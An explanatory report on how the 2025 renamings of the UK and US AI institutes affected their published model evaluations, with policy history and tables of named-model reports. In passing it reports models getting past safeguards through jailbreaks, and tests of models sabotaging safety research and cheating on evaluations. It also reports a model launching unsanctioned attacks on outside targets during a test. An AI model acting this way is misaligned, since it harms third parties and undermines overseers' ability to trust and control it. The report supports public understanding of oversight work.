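# How the 2025 changes to the US and UK AI institutes affected what they publish about AI models

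## The two institutes and their model reports before 2025

The United Kingdom and the United States each run a government body that tests the most advanced AI models and publishes some of its findings. The two governments announced these bodies, both called the "AI Safety Institute", within a week of each other in the autumn of 2023. The British body (the UK institute) became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, and the American one (the US center) became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Before 2025 they published little about AI models, mainly three sets of test results from 2024. These mostly covered cyberattacks, biology, software work and how easily users can get round a model's defences.

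### Founding and powers

The UK institute is the older by a few days. The prime minister announced it on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* by Michelle Donelan (2023), then technology secretary. It began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the government had announced that April and backed with £100 million. The government now made the team a permanent part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set out three jobs: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic research on their safety, and sharing what the institute learned with governments, companies and the public. The tests were to cover help with cyberattacks and weapons, bias, persuasion, effects on democracy, and the chance that people lose control of a system altogether. "Both AI safety and security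 are in scope", DSIT wrote, using "security" to mean protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft and leaks.

The US government announced its AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The institute was based on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement science and technical standards. It launched in February 2024, as Nextgov reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). An executive order is a weaker foundation than a statute, and the next president can cancel it, as VentureBeat pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic agree to send models to US government* some months before the 2024 election.

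Neither institute is a regulator. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) grouped the two with their Japanese counterpart as technical government institutions with a clear safety mandate and no regulatory powers. DSIT wrote from the start that the UK institute "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions" and that its work would depend on access to models. The leading companies had pledged this access to the Taskforce. The US institute got access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's major new models, before and after release, through memoranda of understanding that NIST announced on 29 August 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. VentureBeat noted that the US institute could not punish a company that held a model back or pull a model that failed a test.

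This has not changed much since. In November 2024 the UK government was planning to give its institute a statutory basis. But in the United States, The Next Web reported in 2026 that the agreements were still voluntary, that companies could leave them at any time, and that no law required testing before release or let the center delay a launch. An institute that depends on a developer's goodwill for early access has some reason to be tactful about what it publishes. This is only an inference from the incentives, but it applies as much to the years before the renamings as to those after.

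### What a model test consists of

Both institutes concentrate on frontier models. Demos and GovAI (2024) quote the UK government's definition from its 2023 AI summit, which covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A model therefore stops counting as a frontier model when newer ones overtake it, as has now happened to every model the institutes tested in 2024.

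A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Testers use it to compare one model with another, or with people. The US center used one called LAB-Bench, whose public version has 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical biology research. LAB-Bench's makers also collected answers from PhD-level biologists for comparison.

Cyber tests are usually "capture the flag" challenges. Someone hides a string of text, the flag, in a computer system, and the contestant has to break in or decode something to get it. To test a model, the testers give it a description of the task and a list of tools. The model then works as an agent, which means it acts in a loop. It writes a command, the testers' software runs the command on an isolated machine and returns the result, and this repeats until the model submits the flag or runs out of turns.

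Safeguards are the training and filters meant to stop a model from answering harmful requests. Testers attack them with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make the model answer anyway.

In a pre-deployment test, a developer gives an institute access to a model before launch so that the institute can test it. Staff first run the model on a practice set of tasks, fix whatever is hindering it, and then run the full set. Such a test tends to understate what a model can do, because staff have little time and users will later have months to find better methods. The developer usually publishes a system card with the model, which describes the developer's own tests, the risks it sees and the safeguards it has added.

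Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and test them without asking the developer. The two institutes and their Singaporean counterpart did this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024. NIST said the aim was to learn how to run a test jointly, and conceded that two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy to separate leading models. But the British and American institutes had tested a named open-weight model together before either changed its name.

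### The results of 2024

In May 2024 the UK institute published *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, its first technical post on model evaluations. The post reported tests that the institute had run in April on five language models already in public use, which it identified only by colour (Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow). The tests covered cyberattack skills, knowledge of chemistry and biology, the ability to act as an agent, and safeguards. The best models solved more than half of a set of capture-the-flag challenges written for high-school students but made little progress on challenges written for university students. The institute tested the safeguards of four models with its own fairly basic attacks, and all four complied with almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. These results showed that safeguards were generally weak, though readers could not tell which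 developer's were weakest. The institute sent each developer detailed findings on its own model.

By November 2024 the institutes were naming the model they tested. Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October, and on 19 November the two institutes published the results of their joint pre-deployment test. They published a summary for general readers, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, which the UK institute also posted, and a technical report of more than 45 pages by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the names the institutes then used. The tests covered four domains: biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. The UK institute had also tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With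 U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

Although the evaluation was called "joint", each institute ran its own tests, and the technical report presents their methods and results in separate chapters. The US center used public benchmarks, which anyone can rerun, but a model may have seen the questions in training. The UK institute relied heavily on private material, and 32 of its 47 cyber challenges were its own. That lowers the risk that a model has seen the answers, but outsiders cannot check the work. On the challenges that the UK institute rated as fit for a "cybersecurity apprentice", the new Sonnet solved 36%, against 29% for the best of the older models. Both institutes got past the safeguards, the US center with public jailbreaks in most cases and the UK institute "routinely". The finding in May was much the same, but it did not name the company.

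The second joint report followed on 18 December 2024, thirteen days after OpenAI released its model o1. It again consisted of a summary (NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*) and a technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). This time the institutes covered three domains and left out safeguards, possibly because the version of o1 they received did not have all the protections planned for the public release.

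The US center's main cyber result was that o1 solved 45% of 40 public challenges in at least one of ten tries, while the best older model solved 35%. With only 40 challenges each of those figures has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so the gap by itself would not prove much. The pattern underneath is better evidence. The new model solved everything that any of the older ones had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that had beaten them all. Three challenges of one type is a narrow base, though, and the UK institute's tests pointed the other way if they pointed anywhere: on apprentice-level tasks o1 scored 36%, and the upgraded Sonnet scored 46%. (In the technical report's opening summary o1 has 46% too. The results chapter and NIST's summary both have 36%, so the lower figure is probably right.)

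A month before it reported that 46% for Sonnet, the same institute had given the same model 36% at the same level, on a suite it described in the same terms. The difference could come from changes to the agent software, the number of tries allowed, or something else. Ten percentage points is as large as the gaps between models that these reports were measuring, so scores from different reports, even by one institute, are a poor guide to change over time. It is safer to compare which models the reports name, which subjects they cover and what they leave out.

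### Certificates and sensitive results

In both technical reports, the institutes warned readers not to take the results as a sign that a model was safe or fit for release. Ilott and Leung, the UK institute's director and chief technology officer, put it more bluntly in their November 2024 review, *Our First Year*. They wrote that the tests "are not 'government safety certificates'" and that the institute never endorses the safety of a particular model.

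They also wrote that the institute could not publish all its results, "since they often contain sensitive material". By then it had evaluated 16 models. The May post had covered five, and the Sonnet report, published within days of the review, gave scores for at most four, including the older models used for comparison. So the institute seems to have left a good part of its testing unpublished well before it was renamed. Both joint reports also include biology results only from the US center, with a note that the UK institute "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". The note doesn't include a reason, but the likely one is that the findings contain sensitive material.

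DSIT's founding paper had put bias, manipulation and effects on democracy among the institute's first priorities for testing, and a year later Ilott and Leung still listed "impacts on society" among the targets of its evaluations. But none of the three sets of results from 2024 has a section on these subjects either. So if later model reports don't cover bias, that isn't a change from the earlier ones.

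### National security in 2024

The same caution applies to security testing, since both institutes were already doing it under their old names. Under its founding paper, the UK institute was to draw on the defence and national security community. For the chemistry and biology part of the May 2024 exercise, it chose more than 600 private questions as particularly relevant "in a security context", and it said it was working with government experts on the capabilities that mattered most to national security.

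In the United States the arrangement was more formal. On 20 November 2024, the day after the Sonnet report, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced a group called TRAINS, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. The US center chaired it. Its first members came from the departments of Defense (with the National Security Agency), Energy (with ten national laboratories), Homeland Security (with its cybersecurity agency, CISA) and Health and Human Services (through the National Institutes of Health). They were to jointly develop new tests and assess risks in areas including nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

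The Biden administration's stated reasons for TRAINS included keeping American leadership in AI and stopping adversaries from misusing American innovation. The taskforce continued after that administration ended, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. NIST did not promise in its announcement to publish the group's findings, but some of its members' work became public within a month. For the o1 report, specialists from the National Security Agency and CISA reviewed records of the model's hacking attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

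## The official instructions of 2025

In 2025 the two governments set out what they wanted from their institutes in four public documents. The British ones are a press release of 14 February and a letter to Parliament ten days later. The American ones are a statement by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on 3 June and the White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July. Both governments told their institutes to keep testing whether models can help with cyberattacks and weapons, and both dropped bias as a subject to test. The only instruction to publish model evaluations is in the Action Plan, and it is limited to censorship and political slant in Chinese models.

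### What the UK government asked for

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the risks as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office and study, among other subjects, the use of AI to make images of child abuse. The institute would also assess the risks of frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation.

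Most of this was old, but the 2025 instructions covered a wider range of crimes. DSIT's testing priorities of 2023 had included "cyber-criminality" but not fraud or child abuse images.

The clearest removal is in the press release, which states that the institute will concentrate on the most serious risks and "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Bias had been part of the institute's job since its launch in November 2023, when the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* included "social harms like bias and misinformation" in the remit.

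The institute had done some of this work, too. In a February 2024 paper on its methods, the UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) described an experiment in which a language model gave career advice to fictional teenagers. When told that a teenager interested in French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian instead. The researchers did not name the model, and the institute presented the study as an example of early work shown at the 2023 summit, not as robust evaluation. The institute planned to expand its testing of effects on society, but Kyle moved this kind of study out of its remit.

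Freedom of speech, by contrast, wasn't among DSIT's testing priorities in 2023, so Kyle was ruling out work that nobody had assigned. He may have wanted to reassure Washington. JD Vance, the US vice president, had criticised AI safety efforts at the Paris summit, as MacKenzie noted in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, a press statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

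Kyle (2025) gave more detail in his letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee. He repeated the list of risks but changed the exclusion slightly, to "issues such as bias or freedom of speech". The words "such as" are open-ended, so a reader cannot tell whether the exclusion also covered persuasion, manipulation and psychological harm, which had been among DSIT's priorities in 2023. Kyle wrote that other parts of his department would handle the work on bias, through a competition for technical remedies called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations are adopting AI safely.

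The letter also discusses loss of control, which the press release does not mention. Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility that risks come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He wrote that the country must not ignore this possibility. Someone who read only the press release would therefore think that the government had narrowed the institute's remit more than it had.

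The other is an instruction to be a leader in testing models "wherever they come from", whether they are open or closed. Kyle named no country or company, but he probably had in mind R1, a model anyone can download, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a month earlier. DSIT had already put open models in scope in 2023, but the emphasis on origin was new, and it covers American models as much as Chinese ones.

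Neither document mentions publishing test results. Kyle promised to keep both Houses of Parliament informed about the institute's work, but he could do that without publishing any results. The institute last set out a clear publication policy in its paper of February 2024. It aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information, and it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. Kyle didn't withdraw that policy. He said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", which is roughly right for the security testing but wrong for bias. If publication changed after February 2025, the wording of these two documents was not the cause.

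### What the Commerce Department asked for

The American renaming took longer to settle. In late 2024, before the Trump administration took office, Representative Jay Obernolte had introduced a bill that would have dropped "safety" from the title and called the body the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a plan that kept the word. According to one source who had seen an early draft of the announcement, it gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. Five days later, Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

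His announcement, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), is easiest to judge by comparing it with a memorandum on AI and national security that President Biden issued on 24 October 2024. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has an unofficial copy titled *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). Biden made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing. He told it to lead unclassified tests of frontier models before release, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", which includes a model carrying out malicious acts by itself. Where appropriate, the tests were also to cover privacy, discrimination and bias, and freedom of expression.

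Lutnick kept much of this, some of it nearly word for word. The center would be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. He still listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, in the same order. He dropped system autonomy, bias, civil rights and the explicit mention of testing before release, and he used the word "safety" only in the body's old name.

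Lutnick also told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks", a term he did not define. It presumably means risks that testers can show in an experiment now. If so, the instruction would sideline work on future loss of control. But he introduced the three risks with "such as", so others may qualify, and the center could argue that a model's misbehavior in a test is a demonstrable risk.

The additions mostly concern other countries. Lutnick asked the center to assess "U.S. and adversary AI systems", the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition. He also asked it to look for security holes and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to take control or get at data, and to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This last task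 is odd for a measurement laboratory. Because the center also tests American models, the task gives it a reason to avoid publishing results that foreign regulators could use, although nothing in the statement shows that anyone intended this.

Lutnick gave no instruction about publishing results for American or foreign models. This is weak evidence of a change, because Biden had given no instruction about publishing test results either. Biden's memorandum had the institute send results to the developers, the national security adviser and other agencies, and send the president a summary at least once a year. The institute nevertheless published its reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 within two months of the memorandum. It had therefore been publishing by choice, and could continue or stop without a change to its mandate.

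### The order to publish evaluations of Chinese models

That order came seven weeks after the renaming, in the AI Action Plan. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the full text. The White House assigns the center work in more than a dozen places in the plan. In one, it directs the center to study frontier models from the People's Republic of China and to publish evaluations of them "as appropriate". These evaluations are to cover only whether the models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship.

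The clause is in the plan's section on free speech and American values, not the one on national security testing. Two items earlier, the White House tells NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that use AI. So the US government removed "freedom of expression" from the center's testing list in June, where it had covered possible harm to Americans, and brought it back in July as a test of Chinese models. This is a kind of bias test, although the White House did not call it one.

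The plan's most important tasks for American models are in its national security section. The center is to lead evaluations of frontier systems "in partnership with frontier AI developers", covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The White House's reason is that America leads in AI, so the risks in its models are a preview of what adversaries will soon have. Another clause repeats Lutnick's tasks on adversaries' systems almost verbatim. Neither clause contains an instruction to publish. The plan gives the center a specific reason to publish about Chinese models, but leaves the publication of American results to its discretion and its agreements with developers.

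The clauses also have less force than their wording suggests. They appear under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions", and the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025) described the plan's contents as nonbinding policy goals. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) welcomed the part on frontier-model testing but thought the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and on what agencies did.

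On 30 September, within ten weeks of the AI Action Plan, the center published its evaluation of three DeepSeek models, which it found to lag behind American ones. In NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Lutnick's comment on the evaluation began "Thanks to President Trump's AI Action Plan". NIST also described the evaluation as a response to the plan, and did not credit the renaming.

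But NIST's paraphrase of the plan omits the words "as appropriate" and the limit to talking points and censorship. It says the plan directs the center to "publish evaluations of frontier models from the PRC". Most of the DeepSeek evaluation falls outside the plan's limit, since it also covers performance, cost, security and adoption. Those subjects come from the tasks that Lutnick set in June and the White House repeated in July, but neither text requires the center to publish that work.

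The official account, which credits the president's plan, is the best available evidence of what prompted the report. The plan is the only public instruction that mentions both Chinese models and publication, and the report followed it quickly. But the account may overstate the plan's role, because a cabinet secretary has every reason to credit it for a report that makes American companies look good. The center might well have tested DeepSeek's models anyway because of their sudden popularity, and it had helped to test Meta's Llama, another open-weight model, under its old name.

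### The changes side by side

The table compares the UK institute's 2025 remit with its remit of 2023 and early 2024, and Lutnick's statement with Biden's memorandum. The last column shows what the Action Plan changed in Lutnick's list.

| | UK institute, February 2025 | US center, June 2025 | US center, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Added** | Criminal misuse team; fraud and child abuse images; testing models "wherever they come from" | Adversaries' AI, including backdoors and foreign influence; adoption of foreign models; international competition; resistance to foreign regulation | Party talking points and censorship in PRC models; nuclear, radiological and explosive weapons; research on interpretability and control |
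| **Kept** | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons; open and closed models; loss of control (in Kyle's letter only) | Voluntary agreements with developers; cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons; work with security agencies | Testing with developers; the June tasks on adversaries' AI |
| **Dropped or missing** | Bias, which went to other parts of DSIT; no mention of persuasion | System autonomy; bias and civil rights; explicit mention of tests before release; yearly report to the president | The limit to "demonstrable risks"; any named role for the center in resisting foreign regulation |
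| **Publication of test results** | Nothing | Nothing | "As appropriate", for the political content of PRC models; nothing on American models |

### Reactions at the time

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called the American announcement a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", in a statement that MacKenzie published in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In its report on the announcement, *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), Nextgov also expected testing and guidance to continue, though in support of the administration's light-touch approach to regulation. The institute's core tasks overlap with those in Biden's memorandum, which supports Carson's description. But the description doesn't fit the tasks on international competition and foreign regulation, which Biden had not given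 the institute. Carson had said of the UK institute in February that "the work needs to go on" whatever its name, though he was expressing a hope rather than reporting that the work had continued.

Carson also wanted lawmakers to give the center enough resources and authority. Axios had similarly argued before the renaming that NIST's funding would show the administration's priorities better than a name. The administration had proposed cutting NIST's budget, although ARI noted that the same proposal would maintain funding for AI research.

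Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the British government was now concentrating on the use of frontier AI by the military and security services. The press release and Kyle's letter don't support so strong a conclusion. According to the press release, the laboratory's role is to help assess the risks of frontier models. In his letter, Kyle described the two bodies as already working together on "dual-use" scientific capabilities, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The government didn't propose in either document that the armed forces adopt the models.

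Khlaaf also worried that superficial testing would lead to AI systems being declared safe too early, and she wanted evaluation kept separate from partnerships with industry. She had a better case here, because the same press release announced an agreement between the government and Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services, and included a friendly comment from Anthropic's chief executive. Although a different government unit negotiated the agreement, the government was seeking help from a company whose models its institute tests, which gives ministers some reason to prefer good news about those models.

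Carvão (2025), a senior fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, argued that the American change was one of priorities. He wrote the day after Lutnick's statement that the administration had kept its commitment to AI standards but moved the emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". He rightly found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory. Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had hidden "under the guise of national security", promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, and then required their systems to meet national security standards. The complaint also describes the old institute poorly, since it had no power to regulate.

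A month later Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, went further and saw a move from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. One sign they cited was OpenAI's proposal in March that the institute become a single "front door" to the government for AI companies. This is weak evidence, because Biden had already made the institute the main point of contact for developers. They also analysed 10,068 public comments on the coming Action Plan and found that close to 94% of civil society respondents stressed the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of submissions from large technology companies favoured faster development. These figures are some evidence of what people wanted from the plan, but little evidence of what the center would do.

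Their main claim holds up better when Lutnick's list is compared with Biden's, since the subjects that disappeared were autonomy and civil rights, and most of the new ones were about rivalry with other countries. The White House's Action Plan, published twenty days after their article, complicates the claim. It gave the center a part in a programme on interpretability (working out why a model produces a particular output), control and robustness, under the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA. At least on paper, this restored the sort of long-term safety research that they feared the center would lose.

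None of these commentators discussed whether the institutes would keep publishing their test results. Carvão and his co-authors came closest when they asked the center to be transparent about how it sets standards.

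## What was tested and what was published

Between November 2024 and the start of December 2026, the two institutes published at least 12 reports that gave their own test results for a named model. Three were joint, six came from the UK institute alone and three from the US center alone. Since June 2025 the US center has published reports only on Chinese models, while the UK institute has reported mostly on American ones. Both institutes tested many more models than they reported on, and some of their findings were published only by the companies that made the models.

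### Twelve named-model reports

The table below lists reports that one or both institutes issued, that contain their own test results, and that name the model in the title or summary. This rule excludes the UK institute's May 2024 post, which identified five models only by colour, and the practice run on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B later that year. It also excludes posts about methods, such as *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from CAISI (the US institute's name since 2025) on tools for catching models that cheat in tests.

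The UK rows come from the full list of blog posts on the website of the UK institute, AISI. Only the newest, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), comes from a separate research page. Several posts on the list have no date, so the table gives a date range based on the dated posts around them.

The American record is harder to search because NIST's list of the center's news has no dates and shows only the opening words of each item. The center's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, does not appear there by name. The table includes it with an approximate date and on weaker evidence than the other rows. There may be other American reports that can't be identified from the list.

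| Published | Issuer | Model | Developer's country | Subject | Tested before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 Nov 2024 | Joint | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | US | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | Yes |
| 18 Dec 2024 | Joint | o1 | US | Biology, cyber, software and AI development | Yes |
| 30 Sep 2025 | US center | Three DeepSeek models | China | Performance, cost, security, censorship, adoption | No |
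| 26 Nov 2025 | UK institute | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | US | Misalignment (models acting against their users' or developers' intentions) | Opus 4.5 yes; others not stated |
| Late 2025 | US center | Kimi K2 Thinking | China | General benchmarks | No |
| Mar–Apr 2026 | UK institute | Claude Mythos Preview | US | Cyber | Not stated |
| Apr–May 2026 | UK institute | GPT-5.5 | US | Cyber | Not stated |
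| Spring 2026 | US center | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | General benchmarks | No |
| July 2026 | UK institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Cyber, compared with closed models | No |
| About 23 July 2026 | Joint | Kimi K3 | China | Cyber | Probably not |
| 28 Sep 2026 | UK institute | GPT-6 Astra | US | Unsanctioned attacks in simulations | Yes |
| 1 Dec 2026 | UK institute | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | US | Cyber | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra yes; GPT-5.6 Sol not stated |

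The rule probably undercounts the UK institute. In early 2026 the institute posted results for seven language models on two simulated networks, and in April it posted an update on whether "recent frontier models" would sabotage safety research. Neither summary names a model, though the full texts may. In October it published an inquiry into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked outside targets during one of the institute's own tests, but this is an accident investigation rather than a set of test results. Adding all three would raise the number of reports by the UK institute alone from six to nine.

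The US center has signed four of these reports since its renaming, three alone and one with the UK institute, and all four are about Chinese models. The UK institute has signed seven since its own renaming, five on American models and two on Chinese ones. The US center's focus on Chinese models fits the AI Action Plan, which requests published evaluations only of Chinese models. But the 2025 instructions didn't require the center to leave out American models. Lutnick had told it to assess both American and adversary systems, and neither his statement nor the plan called for keeping American results private. In June 2026 the administration did stop the center from publishing its model assessments, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI policy. By then the center had issued three reports on Chinese models since its renaming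 and none on American ones.

With only two reports before the renaming and four after it, any pattern could be due to chance. The center's May 2026 statement shows that it had continued testing American models, so a halt in testing doesn't explain the pattern, and someone was choosing which results to publish.

The subjects have narrowed too. Both joint reports from 2024 had a chapter of biology results from the US center. Since its renaming, the UK institute has signed seven reports, none of which mentions biology or chemistry in its title or summary. The US center has published nothing that could include such results for a named American model. The UK institute still works on biology. In October 2026 it posted two studies of specialised biological AI tools. One is about whether coding agents can rebuild such tools from a published paper, but the summaries do not name the agents.

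The dates fit badly with the idea that the British institute's renaming made it more reluctant to name models. After the o1 report, it published no named-model report for more than eleven months, but that gap began two months before the renaming. Between the renaming and late November 2025, it published 22 other posts, on topics including research methods, criminal misuse and elections. In 2026 it signed six named-model reports in about eight months, more than in all the time before. If the new name did make the institute cautious about naming American models, that caution had ended within about a year.

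Even when the institutes tested a model before its release, they published the results afterwards. The Sonnet and o1 reports both appeared after the models did. The GPT-6.2 Astra findings came out about two weeks after that model went on general sale, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The British prime minister saw them earlier. After the renamings, as before, governments and developers learn the results first, and users learn them, if at all, when they already have the model.

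### Nineteen months without a joint report

The third joint report, on the cyber capabilities of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, is undated on AISI's list but appears between two posts dated 23 July 2026. That is about 19 months after the o1 report, which came out on 18 December 2024. AISI's list shows no other joint report between those dates. NIST's lists show none either, but they are less reliable for checking this because their entries are cut short.

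Other kinds of cooperation continued. In July 2025 the UK institute posted the results of an international exercise to test AI agents, and that September both institutes posted accounts of their work with American developers. The US and UK governments had signed an agreement in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. According to Transformer, it was still in place in mid-2026, so a lapsed agreement cannot explain the gap.

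The renamings don't explain the gap well either, because it began two months before the British institute changed its name and nearly six months before the American one did. The change of administration in Washington in January 2025 fits the timing better, but there is little other evidence for it, and no official has publicly explained why the joint reports stopped. The two institutes may also have continued comparing their results on American models without publishing them.

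The third report is quite different from the first two because Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which the institutes could test without anyone's consent. In 2024 they needed Anthropic and OpenAI to give both governments early access to unreleased models. The 2026 report shows that the institutes can still publish together, but it does not show that they can still do so about an American company's model.

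### Forty evaluations, mostly unpublished

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. It said it had "completed more than 40 such evaluations", some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. Some later accounts wrongly reported 40 published evaluations. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) correctly describes them as "completed".

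By that date the center had published at most five named-model reports, covering seven models because the first DeepSeek report covered three. That is less than a fifth of the more than 40 evaluations. The share may be even lower, because the phrase "such evaluations" follows a sentence about the center's agreements with frontier developers. If the figure includes only tests under those agreements, it excludes the Chinese models. Only the Sonnet and o1 reports would then count, which is at most one evaluation in 20, and both date from before the renaming.

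These fractions are rough because the center did not say when its count began or what it treats as one evaluation. It may have separately counted tests of several versions of one model, or tests of the same model before and after release. But under any plausible way of counting, the number published would be well below the number completed.

The center had an obvious reason to keep some of this work private. Developers often gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards, and a detailed account of what such a model can do might help an attacker. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. This doesn't rule out publishing a summary. For its December 2026 report, AISI tested OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards switched off and published the results with a warning that they do not reflect the public versions.

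The UK institute also left most of its testing unpublished, at least until 2026. It had evaluated 16 models by November 2024 and more than 30 by December 2025, according to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), an article by the British technology trade association techUK. By then its reports on named models had covered five, or about one in six at most: the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and the three Claude models of November 2025. For the rest, it published only pooled results in a report on general trends.

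By the end of 2025, the center had reported on six models by name and the UK institute on five, but they had chosen different models. In 2026 the UK institute's count rose, while the center published nothing about an American model.

### Findings that others published

Some of the institutes' findings appeared in companies' documents instead. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with both institutes. OpenAI credited the US center with finding security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web for its user, and the UK institute with finding ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic described weaknesses the institutes had found in the filters it uses to block dangerous requests. Three months after the US center was renamed, some results of its tests of American products were still being made public, though the companies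 chose what to include.

By mid-2026, public evidence of the US center's testing had apparently faded. Transformer reported that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US center. The article takes this as a sign that the UK institute is better at the work, which may be right, but the cards are weak evidence because developers decide which outside findings to describe and whom to credit. The center may also have reported its findings in classified settings or asked not to be mentioned. According to the same article, the center does appear to have tested Anthropic's model shortly before the US government had the model taken offline, but readers learn nothing about its testing from these cards.

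British officials have been willing to discuss vulnerabilities in general terms. The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) credits the institute with helping companies find and fix weaknesses before their systems are widely used. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute's testing had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. These statements show that the institute is useful, but not which company's safeguards are weakest.

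The center's work has also reached the public through Scale AI, a contractor that supplies data and tests to AI developers. In October 2026 Scale released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, the first from a partnership that it and the center had announced in February 2025, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported. (CAISSI is the center's latest abbreviation, after a second renaming.) The benchmark has 600 questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They answered roughly half correctly, and the best got about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might serve a harmful purpose.

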